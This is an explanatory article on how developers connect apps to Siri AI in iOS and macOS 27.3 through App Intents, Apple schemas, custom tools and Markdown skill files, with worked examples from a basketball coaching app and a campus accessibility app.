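# App skills for Siri AI in iOS and macOS 27.3

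## What could Siri do with other companies' apps before iOS 27.3?

An app skill is a short instruction file in an app that guides Siri AI, Apple's assistant, through requests that take several of the app's actions. Developers write it in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple markup for headings and lists. Apple announced app skills on 3 November 2026, together with the first betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 and the corresponding systems for the iPad and the Vision Pro headset.

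Skills are part of App Intents, a larger system that developers use to make an app's actions and content available to the rest of the device. Siri AI, the version of Siri built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), was released to the public in September 2026. Until the 27.3 betas, it could work freely with another company's app only if the app did one of the things Apple had provided for in advance.

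### Actions, content and set phrases

The basic unit of the system is the App Intent, a piece of code that describes one action to the operating system. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* includes the example of starting a workout in a fitness app. The developer declares what information the action needs (here, perhaps, the type of workout) and writes the code that carries it out and returns a result or an error. Siri, the Shortcuts app and other parts of the system can then run the action from outside the app. Apple advises developers to keep intents broad, so a music app should have a single intent for playing music, with the song or album as a parameter, rather than separate intents for songs and albums.

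Whereas an App Intent describes an action, an app entity is a lightweight description of content in the app that people would recognise. In a session for developers, Apple gave the examples of an event in a calendar app and a message in a mail app. The app keeps the data itself. The entity holds an identifier, some properties such as a title or a date, and a means of searching, so Siri can look up a document in the app when someone asks for it by name.

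An App Shortcut links an App Intent to one or more spoken phrases. *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (Morgan, 2026) describes one from Elite Hoops, Morgan's app for basketball coaches. When a coach says "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", Siri runs the action and asks for the team and the player's name, position and jersey number. The phrase must include the app's name. If the coach also wants to see the team afterwards, someone must first manually build a longer shortcut that combines the two steps.

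### Schemas and domains

People can phrase the same request in many ways, and an App Intent alone does not help Siri to recognise them. Apple therefore supplies schemas, ready-made definitions that it has prepared Siri to handle, for common actions and types of content. Apple's *App schema domains* gives the example of an email app whose developer attaches Apple's schema for creating a draft to one of the app's intents. Siri can then call that intent when a user wants to start a new email in the app.

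A schema also defines the fields for an action. The schema for sending a message, which WWDC Notes' *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* reproduces from a June 2026 Apple session, has fields for the text, recipient, subject, attachments, audio message, locations, links and sending time. Developers have less freedom to design the action, but Apple has done some of the work for them. Morgan, who writes the blog Swiftjective-C, told developers in the June 2026 post *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri* to "absolutely use it" if their apps fitted a schema, because Apple had already trained Siri on these actions. If an app uses the mail schemas, a user can say "Archive book club emails", one of Apple's sample requests, without memorizing a set phrase.

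Apple groups schemas into subject areas called domains. Thirteen domains work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, and a general domain. Eight more, including books, web browsing, journaling, spreadsheets and word processing, work in the Shortcuts app but do not make an app's actions available to Siri. Unlike the other twelve domains that work with Siri, the general domain is not limited to a particular kind of app. Any app that lets people search or open content can use it for requests such as "Find bicycle", but it covers only searching and opening.

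### From SiriKit to Siri AI

Apple has used domains before. SiriKit, its first system for connecting other apps to Siri, arrived with iOS 10 in 2016 and also accepted only certain kinds of task. Packt's *SiriKit Domains* lists messaging, payments, ride booking, restaurant reservations and several others. ArshTechPro's *Bringing Your iOS App to Siri with Apple Intelligence* dates the next system, App Intents, to iOS 16 in 2022. Unlike SiriKit, App Intents let developers describe any action, at least for use in Shortcuts and elsewhere on the device.

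The domains came back in June 2024, when, according to Apple's *App Intents updates*, a dated list of changes, developers could first use schemas to connect apps to Siri and Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features. At its developer conference (WWDC) that month, Apple also showed a more personal Siri that could draw on what was on the screen and in a user's apps. Developers could start preparing for this Siri well before users got it. In November 2024, they could begin testing how to make onscreen content available to Siri. At the time, AppleInsider's *Developers can begin work on an app intent system* recounts, people who had installed iOS 18.1 found little new in Siri beyond a glow animation.

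The more personal Siri did not arrive in 2025 either. In March of that year Apple pulled an iPhone 16 advertisement that had promoted it, which Morgan was still bringing up in November 2026. Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June as "an entirely new version of Siri" that could use personal context and was aware of what was on the screen. Apple (2026) released it to users on 14 September with iOS 27 and the matching updates for its other devices. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, a column on the summer's beta, put the delay at two years.

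### Apps outside the domains

In a June press release on Business Wire, Apple told developers that updates to App Intents would let them connect their apps to Siri AI. Many had spent years writing their own App Intents, and they asked on Apple's developer forums whether those would now work. In the thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah described an app with one intent for creating a tag and another for adding tags to a contact, neither of which matched a schema. Another developer in the thread found Apple's videos and documentation ambiguous, because one page said that Siri AI worked "better" with intents that follow a schema, which seemed to imply that it also worked with the rest. A third pointed to a sample hiking app in Apple's teaching material that has an entity for trails. No domain covers trails, so a user of such an app could not ask Siri to compare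 two routes.

In *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A*, an Apple engineer told svoest that Siri AI could find an app's entities and run its intents only if they followed Apple's schemas. Developers could not define their own. The engineer explained that schemas help the system ask for confirmation before an action with side effects and decide what a locked device should allow, and that they give users a consistent experience across apps. A system that accepted any action would need another way to provide those protections.

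The engineer suggested that everyone else use App Shortcuts or the general search schema. In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a second Apple engineer said App Shortcuts were the best option for apps outside the domains and gave the limit as ten intents. The developer who had asked already had more than ten. Another developer wanted users to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4", which is hard to cover with fixed phrases because the setting, the speaker and the number can all change.

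*Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* describes a developer's test of Siri with Apple's TravelTracking sample app. The request "Find closest landmark in TravelTracking" worked because it was close to one of the app's phrases. "Find Mount Fuji in TravelTracking" didn't resemble any of them and returned nothing, even though the app had added its landmarks to the device's search index. When the developer followed the successful request with "Text the description to Jane", Siri drafted a general sentence about Niagara Falls and did not use the description stored in the app. This was one person's trial of beta software, but the results agree with what Apple's engineers were writing at the time. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, still described the same two ways for an app to work with Siri, a schema or an App Shortcut, for the public version of Siri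 AI in November.

Developers got conflicting advice about whether an app's content needed a schema. One participant in zulfishah's thread understood from an Apple question-and-answer session that only actions needed one, and that entities were discoverable without it. In *IndexedEntity vs CoreSpotlight*, an Apple engineer wrote that without a schema, an app's items would show up in typed searches but Siri could not reach them. A report in *IndexedEntities and Siri AI* supports the engineer's answer. The developer of a campus app for Ohio State University found that a typed search on iOS 27 returned the app's buildings and their accessible entrances, but Siri searched the web when asked about the same places. The developer was thinking of a disabled student asking Siri for "Orton Hall accessible entrance", information that was already on the phone.

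There were exceptions. In July 9to5Mac found that a beta of Siri AI could read the remaining battery charge from the Ford app and from Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, though not from Tesla's own app. SiriKit had included a domain for car commands, which may explain this. Apps that did fit a domain could also work well. The July column in MacStories describes using Siri AI to create a note in Drafts, a writing app by Greg Pierce, in a few seconds. The same column reports that when asked to fetch the latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut, Siri picked the wrong screenshot and could not carry out the two steps in sequence.

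The developer who tested TravelTracking had noticed that the domains matched the apps Apple ships with the phone, such as Mail, Photos and Notes. The day after the November announcement, Morgan made the complaint more general: "Apps do not fit into pretty little boxes." A footnote limits this claim to the app ecosystem as a whole, which is fairer, because the domains suited mail and calendar apps but not apps for basketball, hiking, charts or loudspeakers. Apple could hardly have kept writing a new domain for each of these.

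### The announcement of 3 November 2026

Apple opened a Developer Preview to any app in a notice to developers, quoted at length in *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (Tsai, 2026). The preview is an early-access programme within the 27.3 betas and has three parts.

First, Siri AI can now carry out custom actions, which developers define themselves. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. The developer marks an existing App Intent as a tool, which Siri can then call from a request in ordinary language without needing a schema. Morgan expects a coach to be able to say, "add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops. She's a point guard, number 12", and then ask to see the team. Siri would have to find the Tigers, fill in Maya's details, and run one action to add her and another to open the team. Elite Hoops already had both actions, but Morgan was describing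 what the new system is designed to do and had not yet added the code the app would need for it.

Users may not always have to name the app, either. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, whom Tsai also quotes, gives the example of someone waiting for a car while the ride-sharing app shows the car's progress on the screen. That person can ask Siri to "change the ride address", and Siri will pick the right app.

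Skills are the second part, and Apple presents them as a way to teach Siri AI to combine several actions into one experience. They help when an app offers a dozen or more custom actions, because Siri then has to choose among them and put them in order. Apple acknowledges, in documentation quoted by Viticci (2026) in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, that for a complex request Siri "may need additional guidance on which intent to use".

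The third part concerns content. Siri AI can now bring up any entity in the Spotlight semantic index, whether or not the entity fits a schema. Spotlight is the search function on Apple's devices, and its index is a catalogue of what a user's apps contain. Apple's session *Support semantic search with Core Spotlight* (2024) described the index as private and held on the device. A semantic search matches meaning as well as words, so a search for "mountain holiday" could turn up a note headed "Week in the Alps".

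An app's content enters the index only if the developer puts it there. With Apple's *IndexedEntity*, part of the App Intents framework, the developer chooses which types of entity to include and can then mark the properties people should be able to search, such as the text of a message. This suits collections of a reasonable size. For very large collections, or data on a company's servers, WWDC Notes describe an alternative in which Siri passes the user's words to the app, which does its own search without the matching by meaning. The index is the primary way Siri retrieves an app's content, according to the speaker in an Apple session that appears in Matthew Cassinelli's *How To Register Relevant Content From Your App With the System*.

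Apple was rolling out the new abilities in its own apps at the same time. The part of the notice that Viticci quotes lists fifteen of these apps, including Calendar, Finder and Weather, and gives example requests such as finding a coffee shop the user visited last week or archiving files unopened for more than a year. Pierce, the developer of Drafts, had not expected other companies' apps to get this kind of access before the next WWDC.

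The third part removes the obstacle that the campus app's developer ran into over the summer. Orton Hall's accessible entrance was already in the index, but Siri could not retrieve it because Apple has no schema for buildings. Siri can now retrieve it without one. For Siri to do something with the entrance, such as start directions to the door, the app must also offer an action that Siri can call.

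## How do schemas, tools and skills differ?

A campus app could let a student ask for directions to an accessible entrance, or report that the door there is stuck. For each action, the developer would first look for a matching Apple schema. Apple may have one for directions, since maps is among its schema domains, but probably not for reporting a stuck door. For that action, the developer would write an App Intent and mark it as a tool. If the app later added lift closures, step-free routes and requests for help, the developer could include a skill that explains how to use these actions together.

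Voorhees, who attended Apple's online lab that week, describes schemas, tools and skills as three ways for an app to work with Siri. Schemas and tools each give Siri something it can do. A skill only adds instructions, and as Morgan puts it, "the app intents still do the work," so an app with a skill but no actions would gain nothing from the skill.

The table compares schemas, tools and skills. It also draws on *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (Gubarenko, 2026), notes on developers' questions to Apple's engineers on 5 November. Gubarenko warns that the notes may contain some inaccuracies, but they agree with Voorhees on both numerical limits.

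| | Schema | Tool | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | Apple | The app's developer | The app's developer |
| What the developer supplies | An App Intent with the fields that Apple has set | An App Intent of any design, marked as a tool | A Markdown file of instructions |
| What a user can say | "Archive book club emails" | "Add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops" | A broader request that may take several actions, such as reviewing a coach's drills and adding notes to them |
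| How Siri picks the app or skill | From the app's name or the user's history | The app must be named, on screen, running a Live Activity or the source of a search result | From the skill's short description |
| Main limits | Covers only the actions that Apple has defined | 40 tools per app; no offline use in the preview | 32 tool calls; Siri may not follow the steps exactly |

### Why schemas are still the first choice

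At the lab, Apple said schemas give developers the best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already done the work of making Siri respond to them. A developer who uses a tool takes on much of that work. Siri is already set up to expect a recipient for a message, for instance, but the developer of a custom tool has to explain its action through titles and descriptions, then test whether Siri interprets them correctly.

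Schemas also save developers some programming. According to Apple's guide to App Intents, the developer names a schema in the `AppIntent(schema:)` macro (a short instruction that expands into longer code). Xcode, Apple's programming software, then generates a first version of the intent with the parameters Siri expects.

Schemas also benefit users because Siri can send a schema request to an app that the user has neither named nor opened, which it usually cannot do with a tool. Tools also need an internet connection, because Siri handles tool requests on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI.

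The drawback of schemas is that Apple decides what each action includes. The message schema, for example, has no field for making a message disappear after a day. A messaging app with that feature could use the schema for ordinary messages and a custom tool for disappearing ones, but Siri would then have to choose between two similar actions. The case is simpler for zulfishah's two tagging intents, which matched no schema and could become tools.

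### How an App Intent becomes a tool

Developers can turn an existing App Intent into a tool by adding a new macro to its code, which Apple's engineers described as a small change. They can get help from Siri Integration Advisor and from the coding-agent skills in the Xcode 27.3 beta. The coding-agent skills are instructions that AI programming assistants can use to add Siri support to an app and test it. They are separate from the app skills that Siri reads.

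Apple requires developers to opt in before it opens their existing App Intents to Siri, even if an intent already works in Shortcuts or has an App Shortcut. According to Gubarenko's notes, this is because choosing a tool from ordinary language is a different task from matching a set phrase. If Apple had exposed every intent automatically, Siri might have handled the obvious requests but failed on unusual wordings. Apple wants developers to check how Siri behaves before they release the change to users.

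An intent can work well in Shortcuts and still be hard for Siri to use. People who build a shortcut see the action under the app's name and fill in its fields by hand, so a title such as "Add" may be clear enough. Siri can use only the title, description and parameters to determine whether "Maya's joining us on Saturday" calls for that action.

A tool can take several values from one sentence, including free text, which makes good descriptions even more important. For a request such as "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4", the tool could have separate parameters for the setting, the speaker and the level. Siri can also infer units if the parameter's title and description make clear what the number measures.

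Some actions need a group of values. Apple's engineers gave the example of a flight search, which might need two airports, a date and a number of passengers. The developer can define the group as a temporary app entity, which Siri creates when someone makes the request. Other tools in the app can use the same definition.

Siri can run a tool without bringing the app to the front. The developer can put the action in an App Intents extension, a part of the app that the system can start separately. The engineers said extensions generally start faster than full apps, but did not promise a particular response time. If the app and the extension share the code, the system can use the app when it is already running and start the extension otherwise.

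Because developers opt in to Siri, they can offer an action in Shortcuts but not to Siri. Anders Borum, a developer whom Tsai quotes, would also like to offer actions to Siri but hide them from Shortcuts. Borum is "extremely happy" with the changes and finds that one intent often works for both, but sometimes wants a separate version for each. There is a good case for this, because Shortcuts users can combine small actions, whereas Siri may be more reliable with a single action that does the whole job. If that larger action also appears in Shortcuts, users have one more near-duplicate to look through.

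### How Siri chooses an app

Several apps on the same phone may be able to carry out the same schema action. If someone has both Apple's Notes and Drafts installed and asks Siri to make a note, either app could do it. The simplest way to choose one is to name it in the request. Otherwise, Siri takes into account what the user has done before.

That history can include things the user did without Siri. When someone types a note in Drafts, the app can report the action to the system through `IntentDonationManager`, a part of App Intents. Apple calls such a report a donation. A person who has typed hundreds of notes in Drafts but never made one with Siri could then say "make a note" and have it go to Drafts. Apple's engineers advised developers to donate any action in the app's interface that matches one of its schema intents.

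By contrast, an app's custom tools become available to Siri only when something connects the app to the conversation. The engineers gave four examples: the user names the app, the app is on the screen, the app has an active Live Activity, or a search has just returned one of the app's entities. A Live Activity is a small display that tracks something in progress, such as a delivery or a football match, and stays visible on the lock screen.

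Benjamin Mayo's example, "change the ride address", depends on the Live Activity. If the passenger has two ride-sharing apps, only the one with a current ride has a Live Activity, so there is little doubt about which app to use. Once the ride ends and the Live Activity disappears, the passenger would normally have to open the app or name it.

The search rule would help the student at Ohio State. If Siri finds Orton Hall's accessible entrance in the campus app, the app's tools become available too. The student could then say "report that the door is stuck" without naming the app.

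Siri may also need to know which item the user is looking at in an app. WWDC Notes describe how developers connect an app's views (the parts of its interface) to the entities they display. A coach looking at the Tigers' page could then ask Siri to add a player to "this team".

The engineers said that these restrictions reduce ambiguity. A phone with 30 apps that each offered the maximum number of tools would have 1,200 of them, many with similar names. But the restrictions also make a new custom action harder to reach than a schema action. Someone who asks "where's my parcel?" without naming a delivery app, or having one open or otherwise in context, may not get the delivery app's tool. The engineers did not describe a setting that lets users choose a default app for such requests.

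### The limit of 40 tools

An app can offer Siri up to 40 tools, four times the limit for App Shortcuts, so few apps are likely to need more. A developer at the lab asked whether exposing more intents makes Siri worse at choosing the right one. The engineers advised offering only as many as users need for meaningful actions, and using Siri Evaluations, Apple's test system, to check whether Siri chooses correctly. They expected developers to need several attempts.

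They also recommended keeping each tool focused, for example by having one tool search for a product and another add it to a cart. This fits Apple's older advice to keep intents broad. A shop needs one search tool that takes the product as a parameter, and would gain little from separate tools for shoes and coats. Searching and buying are separate tasks, though, since a user may well want to search without buying.

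Intents that open content can use up more of the allowance, because each one generally has to be for a single type of entity. An app with teams, players and plays may need three. The engineers were not sure whether Apple's schema for opening content could cover such an app, and suggested that the developer who had asked try it.

A tool should also accept many items at once where users are likely to want that. If a coach asks to archive last season's practice plans, an intent that accepts the whole list lets Siri finish in one call instead of making a separate call for each plan. Apple provides the `EntityCollection` type for this. It passes the items' identifiers, so the app doesn't have to load each item in full first.

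### The comparison with the Model Context Protocol

Voorhees compares Siri's tools to the way the Model Context Protocol (MCP) works with Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to other software. A company that wants AI systems to use its service can write a program called an MCP server, which provides a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a definition of the information it needs. The model chooses a tool and supplies that information, and the server carries out the action and returns the result.

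Much about App Intents will be familiar to a developer who has written an MCP server. An intent has a description and parameters, the model decides when to call it, and the app's own code carries out the action. This technique is called tool calling. In Borum's view, Apple "did the obvious (if hard) thing" when it connected tool calling to App Intents.

Apple's tools resemble MCP tools but differ in where they can run and which assistants can use them. An MCP server can run on the user's computer or a remote one, and any assistant that supports the protocol can connect to it. The tools in Apple's preview are part of an app on the user's device. Developers have to write them with Apple's App Intents framework, even if their company already has an MCP server.

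One developer at the lab whose iPhone app controls a Mac app asked where the intents should go. Apple's engineers answered that an intent called on the iPhone does not automatically run on the Mac. They recommended writing the intents for both devices and having the apps send any commands between them. With MCP, an assistant on one machine can call a server on another directly.

MCP also leaves each assistant's maker to decide which connected tools to give the model at a given moment. For Siri, Apple decides this through its context rules, which developers can't change.

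### Adding Maya to the Tigers

Morgan's basketball request shows how much work moves from the coach to Siri. With Elite Hoops' current App Shortcut, the coach says the set phrase and Siri asks for four details. If Siri asks for them one at a time, the coach has to speak five times to add Maya and once more to open the team.

With tools, the coach can put everything into one request, starting with "add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops". Naming the app makes its tools available. Siri then has to match the request to the action for creating a player and find the Tigers among the app's teams.

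In the next sentence, the coach gives Maya's position and number but calls her only "she". Siri has to connect these details with the new player and put each in the right field. Finally, the coach asks to open "that team". Siri must work out that this means the Tigers and pass the team to the second action once the first has succeeded.

Morgan imagines the coach next asking for the team's "press break" plays, which are for getting past full-court defensive pressure, and saying that the team will run them tonight. Siri finds the plays by searching their names and notes for those words. The coach then asks Siri to email the notes to Coach Jones using Mail, without having to name Elite Hoops or list the plays again. The conversation has moved from a basketball app to an email app, and Apple has a domain for email but not for basketball.

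Shortcuts could already find content and email it, as Morgan acknowledges, but someone had to build the sequence beforehand. Siri should now be able to build it during the conversation, but it still needs the relevant information. For example, Siri can identify which plays matter tonight because the coach has said so, and could not have inferred this from Maya joining the team.

### What a skill adds

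Siri can handle the Maya request without a skill, because it can chain tools by itself and the coach has named both actions and their order. Apple's engineers recommended skills for requests that require knowledge of the app's subject or whose steps vary.

In the documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple suggests that a skill could specify which intent Siri should use for each step, in what order, how to distinguish similar intents or entities, and what to avoid. Most of this fits poorly in a tool's description, which covers a single action, because the difficulty often lies in how several actions relate.

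For example, coaches use the same drill in many practices. If a coach says "the passing drill was too slow on Tuesday", the comment might belong only with Tuesday's practice, or with the drill in the coach's library, where it will appear every time the drill is used. The tool for editing notes could save it in either place. Morgan's sample skill includes instructions for Siri to distinguish a reusable drill from its use in one practice, and to ask when it is unclear which one the coach means.

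Requests can also involve more than one app. In Apple's example, someone asks Siri to send their favourite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app. Siri has to find the sneakers in the shopping app, look up the partner in Contacts and pass the item to the messaging app. The shopping app's developer can help Siri find the sneakers by explaining in a skill that "favourite" means the items a customer has saved, not the ones they have bought most often. The app's code must also be able to export the sneakers in a form that the messaging app accepts.

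The engineers warned developers not to use a skill to make up for badly designed tools. If two tools have confusing descriptions, it is better to rewrite the descriptions, because Siri can call either tool without using the skill. A skill also does not guarantee that Siri will follow its steps in order. When an app must always check stock, reserve an item and then take payment, the developer should put all three steps into a single tool, so that the app's code keeps them in order.

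## What goes into a skill file?

A skill is a text file called `SKILL.md`. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what it is for. Below the header are the instructions, which the developer writes in ordinary sentences. The campus app could have a skill for students who need step-free access:

```
---
name: step-free-access
description: Help people find step-free routes on campus, check lifts, report access problems and ask for help.
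---
Find the building first. If the name fits more than one
building, ask which one the person means.

Before giving a route to an upper floor, use the lift
closures tool to check that the lift is working.

Use the report problem tool for faults such as a stuck
door. Use the request help tool when the person needs
someone to come.

Do not suggest an entrance with steps, even if it is closer.
```

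This example is invented, but its layout follows the sample skill Morgan published for Elite Hoops. The lines between the two rows of hyphens are the header, or front matter. Developers write it in YAML, a simple format in which each line gives a field's name and value. The rest is Markdown, so a longer skill could have headings and lists.

Siri uses the description to decide whether a skill suits a request, and reads the instructions only after that. The description therefore has to cover the kinds of requests people will make. If the description above said only "Accessibility features", Siri might not connect it with the question "is the lift in the library working?"

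### Where the file goes

In Xcode, the developer adds a Skills Bundle to the app's target, which is the part of a project that Xcode builds into the finished app. The bundle is a folder called `Skills.skillsbundle`. Inside it, each skill has its own folder with a `SKILL.md` file:

```
Skills.skillsbundle/
└── Skills/
    ├── step-free-access/
    │   └── SKILL.md
    └── timetable/
        └── SKILL.md
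```

An app can have several skills. The campus app might have a second one for timetables, since Siri does not need to read about lifts to answer a question about Thursday's lectures. But each extra skill gives Siri another description to consider. If the timetable skill's description also included "help students get to lectures", Siri could reasonably choose either skill when a wheelchair user asks how to reach a lecture on the third floor.

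The bundle is part of the app, so users don't have to install it separately, but a developer has to build a new version of the app to correct a sentence in a skill.

### What the instructions should cover

The campus skill includes the four kinds of guidance that Apple suggests in the documentation Viticci quotes. It explains which intent to use for each part of a request, separating a report about a stuck door from a call for help. It puts the building first, then the lift check, then the route. It also explains how to resolve an unclear building name and rules out entrances with steps.

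Some of these instructions are safer to leave in the skill than others. If Siri skips the question about the building, the student will probably notice that the directions lead to the wrong place. If Siri skips the lift check, a wheelchair user may not find out that a lift is broken until they reach it. Apple's engineers recommended a single tool for steps that must always happen together, so the route tool should check the lifts itself. The skill could then include instructions for when a lift is out of order, such as offering to request help.

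At the lab on 5 November, a developer asked how a skill should refer to an app's tools. According to Gubarenko's notes, the engineers recommended natural language, such as "get car tool", over the name of the intent in the app's Swift code. They also advised against mangled identifiers, the long coded names that programming software generates for its own use. With plain names, a programmer who later renames `GetCarIntent` in the code does not have to change the skill as well.

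The engineers also wanted tool names, tool descriptions and skill instructions to reinforce each other. Suppose the campus app's tool has the title "Log maintenance ticket", but the skill calls it the "report problem tool". Siri might still match the two names, but the difference adds a chance of error. It would be worse if the tool's description mentioned only heating and lighting faults while the skill used the tool to report stuck doors.

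Developers therefore have to write the skill and the tool descriptions together. The person who knows most about the subject, perhaps someone in the university's disability office, could draft the skill without knowing any Swift. A programmer would still have to check that each tool it mentions exists and does what the skill requires.

### A worked example: the coaching library

Morgan's sample skill for Elite Hoops, `coaching-library`, has about 130 words of instructions. Morgan wrote it before turning the app's intents into tools, so Siri could not yet have followed this sketch in the app. It is still useful because almost every sentence guards against a particular mistake.

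The description covers finding, reviewing, adding notes to and sharing plays, drills and practice plans. It leaves out players and teams, so a request to add Maya to the Tigers falls outside the skill, and Siri can handle it with the tools alone.

The instructions start from what the coach wants to achieve, because a coach may describe "a basketball concept" or a change instead of naming an item in the app. A coach might ask, "what have we got against a zone?" (a defence in which each player guards an area of the court). Siri could look for something titled "zone", or treat this as a general basketball question and search the web. The instruction directs Siri to the coach's own plays.

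However, this sentence can help only after Siri has chosen the skill. The coach's question contains none of the words "play", "drill" or "practice plan", and the description does not mention tactics. Morgan could make the skill easier to find by saying in the description that coaches may ask about defences, offences or things to work on.

Siri should then use the request, the conversation so far and whatever is on the screen to identify the content. If a coach has a drill open and says "make a note that this took too long", Siri should take "this" to mean that drill rather than ask which one. The skill also directs Siri to search notes and other properties as well as names. Teams often give plays code names, so a play called "Fist" may answer the question about zones, but only its notes would show that. This works only if the app has made the notes searchable.

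Siri should remember what it has found. If a coach has just received a list of three plays and says "email the second one", Siri should pick the second play from that list rather than search for a play called "second". When it's unclear which item the user means, Siri should ask. A library might contain two versions of the same passing drill, one for the under-12s and one for the seniors, and a guess would be wrong about half the time.

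The skill directs Siri to base reviews and summaries on what the coach has saved. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about basketball, so when asked to summarise "our defensive drills" it can write a convincing paragraph about drills the team has never done, much as Siri did with Niagara Falls in the TravelTracking trial.

Only one action appears by name, "the edit coaching notes action", which Siri should use to record feedback. The wording follows the engineers' advice on plain language. Without this instruction, Siri might take "make a note that the passing drill was too slow" as a request for Apple's Notes app and put the comment there.

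The file tells Siri to add to the existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them. This may be its most important instruction, since one careless edit could erase a season of comments. If the app's action replaces the whole text, Siri has to fetch the old notes, add the new comment and send everything back. An action that adds text by default, with a separate option for replacing it, would protect the notes even if Siri overlooked the instruction.

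The last two instructions concern sharing. Siri should send the content in its "available transferable representation", meaning a form the app can export, such as text, an image or a PDF. Otherwise Siri might describe a play in its own words when the assistant coach needed the diagram. If the recipient or the item is ambiguous, Siri should clarify before sending anything, because an email to the wrong person is hard to take back.

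"Transferable representation" is a programmer's phrase, taken from Apple's term for exportable content. It does not quite break the engineers' rule, because it is not the name of a type in the code, but "send the diagram as a PDF if there is one" would be clearer to both Siri and a coach checking the file.

Most of the skill deals with ambiguity. Three of its instructions tell Siri to ask, clarify or distinguish, while only one names an action and very little covers the order of steps. This suits a library, where people search, read and make notes in any order. A skill for an airline would probably need more about order, since a passenger has to choose a flight before a seat.

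### The skills that Apple wrote

Apple included three skills of its own in the first beta of iOS 27.3. Viticci looked at several of them and reports that one teaches Siri how to select and edit text in the Notes app. He also mentions skills for managing files, in the plural, so these may be the other two.

Apple already has schemas for Notes, and a schema is enough for creating a note. Editing one is harder. If someone says "make the second paragraph friendlier", Siri has to find the paragraph, select it, write a new version and replace the old one without changing the rest of the note. Apple can design any schema it likes, but it evidently still found written instructions useful for editing.

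According to Viticci, Apple's file skills explain the App Intents tools for files by giving their equivalents in bash, a program that lets people control a computer by typing commands. In bash, `ls` lists the contents of a folder, for instance, and `mv` moves or renames a file. The commands are only a comparison, and the App Intents tools still perform the actions.

Comparing a new tool to a shell command is a sensible way to explain it to a language model, because the model's training data includes an enormous number of shell commands, along with manuals and people's questions about them. If a skill compares a tool to `mv`, the model can largely infer what information the tool needs and what should happen to the file, which a description written from scratch would have to spell out.

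Other developers could borrow the idea, but only where the comparison is accurate. The command `rm` deletes a file without moving it to the Trash. An app that keeps deleted items for 30 days should not compare its delete tool to `rm`, because Siri might then warn people that the deletion is permanent. There is no familiar command for adding feedback to a basketball drill, so Morgan's ordinary sentences are a better model for most apps.

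### The Agent Skills format

At an Apple lab in June 2026, a developer asked why the company had chosen fixed schemas over something more flexible, and suggested Markdown skills that refer to an app's entities. Developers already knew the idea from coding agents. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills for its Claude models in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December, so that other companies' agents could use it. Voorhees points out that Siri's skills combine Markdown instructions with a YAML header, as skills for Codex and Claude Code do.

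In the Agent Skills format, the header must have a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, all lowercase letters, numbers or hyphens, and must match the skill's folder name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should explain what the skill does and when to use it. Morgan's skill meets these requirements, although its description is clearer about what the skill does than about when Siri should use it.

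The header can also have optional fields. Playbooks' *App Intents Integration*, a page in a directory of skills, shows a skill that helps coding agents write App Intents. Its header includes a licence and a version number, which matter when strangers copy and adapt one another's files. Its description begins with "Use when" and then lists many technical terms a programmer might use. The file is 36.5 kilobytes, more than 30 times the size of Morgan's.

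A second skill in the same directory, Playbooks' *App Intents*, has an `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking for permission each time. The three listed let the agent read files, find them by name and search their contents. None of them changes a file, so the agent would still need the usual permission to edit the developer's code.

Besides the `SKILL.md` file, a skill's folder can hold scripts (small programs that the agent can run), reference documents and other material such as templates. The review skill on skills.sh's *app-intents* page sends the agent to a separate document for each stage, including one for parameters and another for entities. This keeps the main file short, and an agent that only has to check an app's parameters can open just the document it needs.

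Viticci writes that Apple is "fully supporting" the Agent Skills format, and there is good evidence that it supports the basic parts. He lists new functions in the beta's planner, including one that gives Siri the names and descriptions of the available skills and another that loads a skill's instructions. No function on the list runs a script or opens a reference document. Siri may have some other way to open extra files, but developers would be wise to put everything Siri needs in `SKILL.md` until they have tested this.

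The lack of scripts matters less for an app than it would for a coding agent, which needs them because it often works on a computer where nobody has prepared a tool for the job. An app already contains code, and the developer can make any part of it available to Siri as a tool. For example, if a coach wants to know which drills the team has used most this season, the app can count them and return the answer.

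The two kinds of skill also reach people differently. A programmer installs the skill described in *Swift-ios-skills app-intents* by running a command that downloads it from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and copies it into the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills. The programmer chooses the skill, can read it first and can change any line that doesn't suit the project. People who use Elite Hoops would get `coaching-library` with the app and might never know it existed. This is convenient, because ordinary users could hardly manage skills for dozens of apps, but it leaves the developer responsible for finding mistakes.

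### Could Claude or Codex use the same files?

Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer Tsai quotes, was pleased that Apple had built "exactly what I was looking for" and suggested that the files could also guide "any agent like Claude or Codex". None of the developers in Tsai's collection reports trying this, but the format indicates how well it would work.

The text should be easy to reuse in Claude Code. Morgan could copy the `coaching-library` folder into Claude Code's skills folder on a Mac, and the header already has the fields Claude Code needs. The instructions would also make sense, except for the mention of onscreen context, because a coding agent in a text window does not normally see which drill the coach has open.

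The skill refers to the edit coaching notes action, which is an App Intent, and Claude Code cannot call App Intents the way Siri does. On a Mac, Claude Code can run shortcuts from the command line, so the coach could build a shortcut for each action. Alternatively, the developer could offer the same actions through an MCP server. The engineers' advice on naming would help here, because "the edit coaching notes action" could also refer to an MCP tool, whereas the name of a Swift type would mean nothing outside the app.

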